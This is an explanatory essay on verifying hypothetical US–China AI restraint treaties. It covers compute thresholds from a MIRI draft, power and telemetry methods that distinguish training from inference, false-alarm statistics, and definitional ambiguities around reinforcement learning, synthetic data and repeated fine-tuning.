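# Why evidence of cheating on AI restraint agreements would be ambiguous

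## What an AI restraint agreement would limit and what counts as evidence of a breach

In an AI restraint agreement, states agree to limit some part of AI development, such as the size of training runs, the number of chips a country holds or the capabilities of its models. Each state would have to judge whether the others were complying, using power readings, chip counts, inspections, intelligence and the behavior of the models the others release. Much of this evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a violation and an innocent explanation are both plausible. A state that makes an accusation based on ambiguous evidence can wreck an agreement that everyone was keeping, but if it says nothing, it can allow a real violation to continue.

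No such agreement is in force between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, but a detailed draft exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the articles of a possible treaty, with commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the danger that AI far smarter than humans would escape human control. The draft is stricter than most governments would contemplate today, and they call its numbers best guesses, but it is specific enough to show what an accuser would have to prove.

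### Chips, training and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is computation that changes the weights. The developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Inference is computation that runs the model without changing its weights, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Developers do both on AI chips, which are processors designed to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel.

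The size of a training run is the number of calculations it uses, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, made by the American company Nvidia and rated at 990 trillion such operations a second in the 16-bit format common in AI work. A quantity of chips can be given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

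One H100 running at full capacity for a year would complete about 3 × 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or nearly a century on that one chip. Developers therefore use thousands of chips at once. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on these chips, which are expensive, specialized, and needed in such large numbers for a frontier project that outsiders have something to look for.

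### What the limits would be

The simplest proposal is a cap on training compute. The MIRI draft has three thresholds, and the last column below shows how long a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, the most the draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would take to reach each one at half its rated speed. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Threshold in the MIRI draft | Size | Effect | Time on 16 H100s at half speed |
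|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval before they start, and inspectors watch the run | About 2 weeks |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Ban on larger runs that modify an existing model | About 5 months |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on any larger run | About 4 years |

The middle row exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those weights, but it could forbid heavy further training. Scher and colleagues argue that the limit on unmonitored clusters would make illegally large training runs on those clusters infeasibly slow. That seems right for the Strict Threshold, but it is much less clear for the post-training limit, which one permitted cluster could reach in five months. Even quite small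 holdings of chips could therefore lead to disputes.

A compute cap is an indirect way to limit what a model can do. The MIRI researchers write that they would have preferred to limit capability directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training, and a limit that can only be checked afterwards comes too late for their purpose. A capability limit also needs a trusted test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the difficulties: the tester must know that the model being tested is the one the developer really uses, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the science of evaluation is at an early stage. A surprising test score would be evidence of a breach, but it would leave a good deal of room for argument.

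Any limit on training depends on registering chips, since a state can hardly check the use of hardware it has not located. The MIRI draft would require governments to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor every larger cluster. An undeclared cluster would then be a breach regardless of how it was used. For declared clusters, the natural check is compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of its work and the verifier confirms that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could feasibly be verified, given political will, but report that most of the methods they surveyed need years of research first. Until then, on-site inspectors would have to do much of the checking that instruments cannot yet do.

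The most contentious limit is a ban on some research. Compute caps become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. By an estimate used in the MIRI paper, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. After three years at that pace, a run at the 10²⁴ cap would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger would have at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. The draft would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI capability, and would allow only listed techniques in runs above the Monitored Threshold. Evidence of a breach would come mainly from interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers able to do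 such work. It could also come from inspectors finding an undeclared method in the training code that developers submit for approval.

### Who would monitor

Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of sites that another party has named as suspicious. Its proactive decisions need consensus, so on a plain reading of the draft, either government could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to decide what the refusal meant.

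A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check their use and police the research limits day to day. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the government concerned would report it, estimate its size and give the Body's staff supervised access to the code and data. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had both approved it in writing. The Body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The two governments would also keep using national technical means, which are satellites, signals intelligence and other tools for monitoring another state without its help. An accuser might therefore have both shared evidence that everyone can examine and secret evidence that it would rather not show.

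### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The talks between Washington and Beijing have so far dealt with communication. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month. In September they established a regular dialogue on AI, which they agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, warned at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

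The dialogue covers model testing and the reporting of serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting added no such commitment. Afterwards, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and to launch no major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Without that explanation, it would be hard to accuse either of breaking the agreement. At the same summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control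 (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

None of these understandings binds either country to a limit on training compute, chip holdings, capability or research, so a dispute over cheating on such a limit is hypothetical for now. The closest real cases are the disputes over American chip export controls and over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The Commerce Department tightened the export controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, extending them to overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Both disputes raise similar problems of proof, but neither is about whether a state broke a mutual promise to restrain its AI development.

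### What an accuser has to show

Suppose an agreement like MIRI's is in force, and inspectors compare a data center's records with the chip time its 10,000 H100s had available over a month. They find that 8 percent of the chip time is unexplained. With the chips running at half speed, that is just enough computation for a run at the Strict Threshold.

Everyone can agree that hours are missing from a log of chip use and still not know why. The chips might have been used for a secret training run, but they might also have sat idle or broken down, or a careless operator might have failed to log their work.

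Even if the activity was training, whether it broke the rule depends on definitions. Under the MIRI draft, the verifier would count operations in two ways, once converted to the 16-bit format and once in whatever format the developer used, and take the higher figure. The Technical Body could exempt work on safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medicine, even above the Strict Threshold. Its Director-General could also change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if delay posed a security risk. A run could in principle become illegal after it started, so the accuser needs to know when the training took place as well as how many operations it used.

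Evidence of a breach may not show whether it was deliberate. A developer may have underestimated the size of its run, or a manager may have hidden it from the government. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, unauthorized development that violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accuser would not have to prove intent, but a foreign ministry would still want to know whether the breach was a plot or a mistake before choosing a response.

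Finally, it may be unclear which state is responsible, since the chips may be in one country and the company renting them from another. Under the draft, each party would promise not to conduct forbidden runs or permit them within its jurisdiction, so a government could breach the agreement through its own project or by tolerating someone else's. It would also have to report and halt any forbidden run it discovered. If one were found in its territory, the government could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had only just learned of it.

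The same evidence rarely answers all of these questions. A power reading is evidence of what a data center was doing, but hardly of who ordered it. An intercepted message might reveal the order but not the size of the run. An accuser who is 80 percent sure of each of the four answers, given the answers before it, should be only 41 percent sure of the whole charge. To demand that the run stop, the accuser needs to prove only the event and the breach, but to justify sanctions against a government for cheating, it needs to prove the rest as well.

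### Ambiguous evidence and missing evidence

Evidence is ambiguous when the parties to an agreement have it but it doesn't settle whether a breach occurred. Failing to detect a breach is a separate problem. If a state trains a forbidden model at a site that no other party knows about, the others have no evidence to argue over because their monitoring doesn't cover the site.

These problems can be separated by measuring a test's detection rate, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. A power monitor that flagged 95 percent of forbidden runs and 50 percent of innocent workloads would miss few violations, but its alarms would be weak evidence of a breach. A whistleblower program that exposed only 10 percent of violations and wrongly accused one innocent project in a thousand would miss most violations, but the other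 parties should take any accusation it produced very seriously. (Both sets of figures are invented.) Adding sensors may improve coverage while making ambiguity worse, because they produce more alarms that someone has to explain.

The strength of an alarm is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. For a simple alarm this is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so 1.9 for the power monitor and 100 for the whistleblower program. A rule of probability theory, Bayes' rule, gives the effect of such evidence on a belief:

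posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the evidence came in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A test with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent has a likelihood ratio of 9, so an alarm multiplies the prior odds by 9. If a government initially puts the chance of cheating at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, an alarm raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 32 percent. A more suspicious government that starts at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7, ends at 27 to 7, or 79 percent. Both governments have reasoned correctly from the same alarm and agree about how good the test is, but the first still thinks the accused is probably innocent, while the second thinks it probably cheated.

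The rule also shows how strong evidence must be to overcome trust. To raise its estimate of the chance of cheating from 5 percent to 95 percent, the first government would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361. A test that detects 90 percent of breaches would reach that ratio only if it flagged no more than about one innocent case in 400.

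## Telling training from inference on the same chips

An agreement like the MIRI draft limits training but allows inference, so an inspector who finds thousands of busy chips has to establish which of the two they are doing. Several researchers tested in 2026 how well an outsider can tell. Their methods rarely missed training when nobody was hiding it. False alarms are the harder problem, because their frequency depends on how well the tester knows what compliant data centers normally run.

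### What the chip does differently

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) puts these multiplications at over 90 percent of the arithmetic in a large language model. The same circuits do this work whether or not the model's weights are changing, and an operator can switch a chip between training and inference by loading different software.

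Inference needs only a forward pass, in which the model produces an answer by multiplying the data by each layer's weights in turn. Training adds two steps to the forward pass. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. In the weight update, the chip reads the weights from memory, adjusts them and writes them back. This step moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips.

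Training on one text takes about as much energy as running the model over three, so a verifier who doesn't know how many texts were processed can't tell training from inference by energy use alone. Measuring how hard the chip is working at a given moment doesn't help much either. Inference starts with prompt processing, when the chip takes in all of the user's text at once, followed by token generation, when it produces the answer one word fragment at a time. Memory speed limits token generation, but arithmetic speed limits prompt processing and most of training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 non-training setups on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte of data it moved. In 101 of the setups, or 35 percent, the figure fell within the range for training.

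The pattern of power use over time is more distinctive, especially in large training runs. Each chip works on its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their results before the next step, so thousands of them compute together and then pause together to communicate. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds during these pauses, and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

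*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training power as a cycle of roughly a second, with computing filling 55 to 80 percent of it. Real runs vary more. A power trace that Jensen and colleagues used dips most deeply about every 22 seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes power that fluctuates 5 to 30 times a second while also rising and falling more slowly.

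### Measuring from the chip to the electricity meter

Measurements taken close to the chip give a verifier the most detail, but they also rely most on equipment that the operator controls. Nvidia's chips already report data such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, totaling about 117 chip-hours. They fitted a random forest, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, here 400. From 30 seconds of readings, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, detecting 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work as training.

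Those are baseline figures, from before the two researchers tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training using 20 families of techniques, then trained the classifier on examples of the disguises. A version trained only on ordinary work detected anywhere from none to all of the disguised runs, depending on the disguise. Once trained on examples of a particular disguise, the classifier detected every run that used it. A real verifier may face disguises it has no examples of, and in the hardest of those cases detection was between 43 and 87 percent. Detection was at least 99.6 percent for disguised jobs that ran on several chips at once. That is encouraging, since a frontier run needs thousands of chips, but the tests never used more than eight. They also left out inference for many users at once, which is how commercial services operate, and assumed that nobody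 had forged the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the forgery problem by measuring from outside. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common category. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

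They also tested the classifier on four ways of disguising training, without first showing it examples of the disguise being tested. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a test for the dip during the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. But these results come from a single chip, and the inference recordings contained only prompt processing, so the classifier was never tested on token generation, which any working chatbot does constantly.

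A probe on every chip would require a great deal of access to a data center. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on the whole facility's power supply could detect training instead. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one. In their model, a single large job takes 90% of the peak power, eight small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background, and the verifier has to decide whether the large job is training or inference. Training makes the power draw oscillate at between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz. Inference in the model causes larger power swings overall, but they are spread across many frequencies because the mix of user requests keeps changing.

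The training rhythm also drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link clogs. To follow the drift, the three researchers borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and finds the path through them, one frequency per frame, with the highest score:

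score = (total brightness along the path − total frequency jumps) ÷ number of frames

Brightness is the logarithm of the power variation at a frequency, compared with the median frequency in the same frame. A path loses one point for each sixteenth of a hertz it jumps. A slowly drifting rhythm scores well because the path can bend to follow it, whereas random fluctuations rarely form a smooth path.

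With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of innocent five-minute windows, the tracker detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 59 percent when it drifted by 0.1 hertz. The tracker worked with two meter readings a second, but with one a second it detected only a third of training runs. The search covered only 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, so it would have to be widened to find a run whose main rhythm repeats every 22 seconds. The tracker detected 27 percent of windows under the strongest concealment that Kimpson and colleagues tried.

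All these methods need at least one instrument the verifier can trust. Monfared and colleagues studied what a verifier can do without one, when both the chip and the computer around it might be compromised. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. Language models running on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger models slowed them more. In another test, they filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable times, asked for a calculation that used it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was no longer in the chip's memory.

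A verifier could use such delays to check a claim that a chip is idle. The delays don't help tell training from inference, because every language model in these experiments was running inference and the researchers didn't try to separate the two. The researchers also gave no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

### What else looks like training

A positive result from the facility meter establishes only that something in the building follows a regular schedule. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training and scored them with three different decision rules, each set to a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Every rule labeled every one of the five as training, in at least 97 percent of traces:

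- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals
- an ordinary non-AI program with a repeating cycle
- a power controller that switches up and down
- a program that calculates how the weights should change but never changes them
- a full training step whose result the operator throws away

If two workloads produce the same power trace, no software that works from the trace can tell them apart. A probe on the chip's own cable can detect the weight update, which would clear many innocent programs. But an update that the operator discards looks the same in the probe's readings as one the operator keeps, so no power measurement can prove that a model's weights changed.

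Nobody has published a count of how common such loads are in real data centers. Batch inference could plausibly produce them, for example when a company runs a new model through a large set of test questions. So could a group of servers that only processes prompts. Ko and Zhu regarded inference as intermittent and small in scale, and left it out of their power model. A year later, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) listed coordinated inference alongside training as a source of fast, correlated power swings. If the newer account is right, a detector designed on the older assumption will wrongly flag more innocent operators than its designers expect.

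The hardware can also produce a rhythm of its own. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found a rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large facility. The controllers on separate chips are not synchronized, so their combined signal grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from synchronized training grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 10,000 chips, the controller signal should be 100 times weaker relative to training than it is on one chip. A verifier could also keep a list of each site's known hardware rhythms, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors, if the operator gave it the access needed to compile one.

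Some of the training a meter detects will be legal. An agreement might allow small runs. Reinforcement learning also mixes inference, which generates text, with training, which updates the weights.

A power signal without the rhythm of training is ambiguous too. Sudden power swings can damage generators and transformers, and some data center projects have failed to win approval because of them. Jensen and colleagues built a battery and filter system that spreads an 80 percent drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. An operator that installs a similar system to satisfy its electricity company will also flatten the signal at any meter upstream. The verifier could put its meter between the batteries and the chips, but it should treat the presence of batteries as weak evidence of cheating.

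### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 observations is training, and that a verifier's test has the baseline rates Rahman and Tajdari reported. Among a million observations, 1,000 are training, and the test flags 989 of them. It also flags 3.06 percent of the other 999,000, which is about 30,600, so only about 3 percent of the flagged observations are training.

In the two researchers' own experiments, where more than half of the data was training, 97 percent of the same test's flags were right. The test's likelihood ratio is 98.9 ÷ 3.06, so a flag multiplies the odds that a workload is training by about 32. The chance that a flag is right therefore also depends on how common training is among the workloads tested. The table gives the share of flags that are right for this test and for a day-long facility test with a detection rate of 87 percent and a false-alarm rate of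 0.1 percent.

| Share of cases that are training | 30 seconds of chip readings | A day of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 8% |

A day contains 2,880 half-minute observations. At a 3.06 percent false-alarm rate, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a verifier can't treat each flag as an incident. It also can't just wait for several flags in a row and multiply their likelihood ratios. That would be valid only if the errors were independent, and a permitted program that looks like training at noon will probably still look like it a minute later.

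The day-long figures in the table come from Kimpson and colleagues, who fixed the false-alarm rate for a whole run in advance. For each five-minute window, they calculate p, the share of simulated innocent windows that score at least as high. They convert p into the factor 1 ÷ (2√p) and keep a running product of the factors. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. A window that scores among the top 1 percent of innocent ones has a factor of at least 5, so five in a row from the start would trigger the alarm. A window with p at one half has a factor of 0.71, which lowers the product. If the windows of an innocent facility are independent and resemble the simulated ones, the chance that its product will ever reach 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Simulations of 2,000 innocent days produced three false alarms, or 0.15 percent, which is consistent with that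 limit.

Against the strongest concealment, this procedure caught 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Most of the improvement over the half-minute test comes from the lower false-alarm rate. If 1 in 1,000 facilities is training, about 31 percent of alarms raised within the first hour would be correct, compared with 47 percent of those raised within a full day. Watching for longer mainly reduces the number of missed runs, but for nearly all of the 13 percent that escaped, the evidence was not growing on average, so this test would never catch them. However, in trials with a small language model, the concealment required 93 percent more computation to reach the same performance.

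In theory, a day-long alarm is strong evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 870, well above the 361 needed to raise a trusting government's belief in a violation from 5 percent to 95 percent. But this applies to one continuous test. A verifier that restarted the test every morning would have about a 31 percent chance of accusing an innocent facility at least once a year, assuming the days were independent.

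### Where the false-alarm rate comes from

The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate comes from simulated innocent facilities. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from what is known about how serving software behaves, and they have not checked it against recordings from a working data center. They acknowledge that the rate holds only if real innocent workloads resemble their model.

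A small gap in the model could make alarms much less reliable. Suppose that 1 percent of innocent facilities (an invented figure) run a regular batch job that the model leaves out and that always triggers the alarm. The actual false-alarm rate is then about 1.1 percent, and the likelihood ratio falls from 870 to 79. After an alarm, the trusting government would be 81 percent sure that the facility was training, instead of 98 percent. Where 1 in 1,000 facilities is training, only 7 percent of alarms would be right. Longer observation would not help, since the batch job would trigger the alarm every day.

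Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from a single H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training labeled all of the innocent prompt processing as training. The version without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4 percent of it, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs that the other version caught. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure. A verifier would face similar differences at every new site, and neither classifier would indicate which mistake to expect.

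To set a reliable threshold, a verifier needs recordings of the particular facility doing work that everyone agrees is innocent. That requires the operator's cooperation before any dispute begins.

### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson also tested a method in which the operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record the chip's current while it does that work, and a monitor later flags anything unlike the recordings. This method doesn't require knowing what innocent work looks like in general. In the test, the declared work was token generation, prompt processing and idling. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, and usually did so within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

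That false-alarm figure rests on little data, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor raised no false alarms during the actual inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, so the result is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. The experiment also used only one chip and one small model. A commercial operator that serves dozens of models would have to declare and record all of them.

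Honest mistakes in the recordings would also cause false alarms. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. In a rougher check, a monitor based on about four minutes of token generation from a single day flagged 29 percent of token generation on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the same run. Kimpson takes this as a reason to record over several days.

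An alarm from this monitor means that the chip did something undeclared, but doesn't identify what. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation. If the agreement requires operators to declare all their work, any undeclared job is a breach, and the accuser doesn't have to prove that it was training. But the breach may be trivial, and a government alleging a forbidden training run still has to show that the run happened and was big enough to be forbidden.

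Power readings are weak evidence of a calculation's size, because the energy it uses also varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated from measurements on A100s that power readings alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. If the verifier can rerun the declared work and has several other powers, the figure falls to 0.059. Even at that ratio, 10,000 H100s could do about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations of hidden work in a month, more than the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold.

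## Activities that fall between training and use

Developers do a great deal of computing that leads to better models without itself changing any weights. Whether a limit on training covers that computing depends on the wording of the rule, so a verifier could still end up in a dispute even if it saw every operation on every chip in a data center and knew exactly when a model's weights changed. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and needs a more precise definition.

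### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts a batch of problems, often several times each, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the adjusted model makes the next attempts. Generating the attempts is inference, which doesn't change the weights. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that this step uses the same software that companies use to serve customers.

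Generation often takes most of the training time. Gholipour and colleagues timed 60 training steps and found that generation took 49 percent of the average step, or 58 percent when the model wrote out longer reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of about 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, over 90 percent. *SRT* (2026) gives an average of 65 percent across four training algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives at least 50 percent, both for a small model with 1.5 billion weights.

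A monitor might therefore see very little that looks like training. For a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, one round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues searched five-minute windows for a training rhythm, and a window that short could fall entirely within one round. Developers can also generate text and train at the same time on different chips, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes. In an experiment in *When Shards Fly* (2026), 16 chips generated text while another 16 trained, and the generating chips paused for just over a second whenever new weights arrived. If accused of using the generating chips for training, the operator could truthfully say that they never calculated a weight update, even though the training run depended on them.

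These figures are mostly shares of time, whereas a treaty would probably count operations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, and training on that token takes about 6. If the developer trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, or 25 percent. Generation can still take 70 percent of the time, because memory speed limits it. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, or 77 percent. An inspector with a log of chip-hours and one with a count of operations could therefore disagree about what the chips were mainly doing.

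Some attempts never affect the weights. In a common method called GRPO, the developer compares each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If every attempt at a problem gets the same score, none of them contributes to the weight update, although generating them used computation. A rule limited to computation that directly updates weights would not cover these attempts.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues partly settles the matter. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. The natural reading is that the whole cycle of generating attempts, scoring them and adjusting the model counts, but a developer could argue that only the adjustment step optimizes anything. Adding a sentence that counts all computation used to generate and score attempts, whether or not the developer trains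 on them, would close this gap.

### Synthetic data and the rules for counting it

Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in later training. Generation and training may happen months apart and in different countries. A monitor at the first site would see a model answering a large batch of questions, and the operator might not know what the answers were for. The operator could describe the job as inference and another government could describe it as the first stage of a training run, without either being dishonest.

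The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cont
 the most detailed guidance on this point. They interpret the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

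The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For ordinary models, it is the compute that contributes directly to weight updates. To decide whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, developers must instead add up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

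The choice of rule can decide whether a run is legal. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a since-revoked American executive order required developers to report, and a developer trains a model with 200 billion weights on 60 trillion tokens. Of these tokens, 10 trillion are synthetic. An earlier model of the same size generated 100 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth.

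| What the rule includes | Added computation | Total (FLOP) | Under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 6 × 2×10¹¹ weights × 6×10¹³ tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Also generating the synthetic data used | 2 × 2×10¹¹ × 1×10¹³ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Also generating the discarded data | 2 × 2×10¹¹ × 9×10¹³ | 1.12 × 10²⁶ | No |

Both governments could accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether there was a breach. Measurement errors would add to the uncertainty, and the Commission tolerates estimates that are off by up to 30 percent.

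Even the Commission's wording is ambiguous in this example. Developers need not count the compute used in failed data-generation experiments if they discard the results. The developer could describe the 90 trillion discarded tokens as such an experiment, although the rule on unused samples would include them. Developers also need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. If the developer had published the 10 trillion tokens it used, the total would apparently fall back to 7.2 × 10²⁵. This exemption may be sensible for a regulator, but under a treaty it would make the legality of a training run depend on whether someone had published the data.

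A harder case is a company that trains a new model on answers its old one gave to customers. The AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the company generated those answers to serve customers. But the answers contributed to the new model, so the computation used to generate them seems to count under the Commission's broader wording. A test based on contribution looks better for a treaty, since inspectors would not have to prove intent. It would require developers to record how much computation went into each synthetic dataset, and to add that amount to the new model's total when they train on the data.

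The MIRI draft has no such rule. Data generation is among the methods that the draft regulates, but the text does not specify whether the operations that produced the data count toward the caps. The two sets of rules differ on other points too:

| Computation | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ threshold | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a separate model to score attempts | Left out | A training run of its own |
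| Training the parent model used in distillation | Left out | A training run of its own |
| Merging several trained models | Includes the compute used to train each | No rule |
| Operations in different number formats | All count equally | The higher of two counts applies |

*Thomson* (2026) illustrates that a developer can comply with the Commission's rules in good faith. Its developers estimated the compute for their larger model stage by stage, including reinforcement learning, and arrived at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Following one of the Commission's formulas, they multiplied the number of chips, the hours, the rated speed and the share of that speed in use. The formula covers everything the chips did during a stage, so developers don't have to sort individual operations into training and inference. But the developers still produce the figure themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*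 (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check such reports.

### Fine-tuning the same model many times

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a narrower task. Nobody disputes that this is training, but the parties may disagree about where one run ends and the next begins.

The MIRI draft caps each post-training run at 10²³ FLOP. A company could fine-tune a model that predates the agreement once a month, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time. Every run would be within the limit, but the total after a year would be 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds even the cap for new models. If each run started from the previous month's weights, the company could call this routine maintenance, and a rival government could call it one long run in twelve parts. The accusation would be much weaker if the company had instead made twelve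 separate products from the same original model, but a monitor that recorded only the size of each run could not distinguish the two cases.

Inspectors could withhold approval, but refusing a run within the limit would start another dispute, and runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

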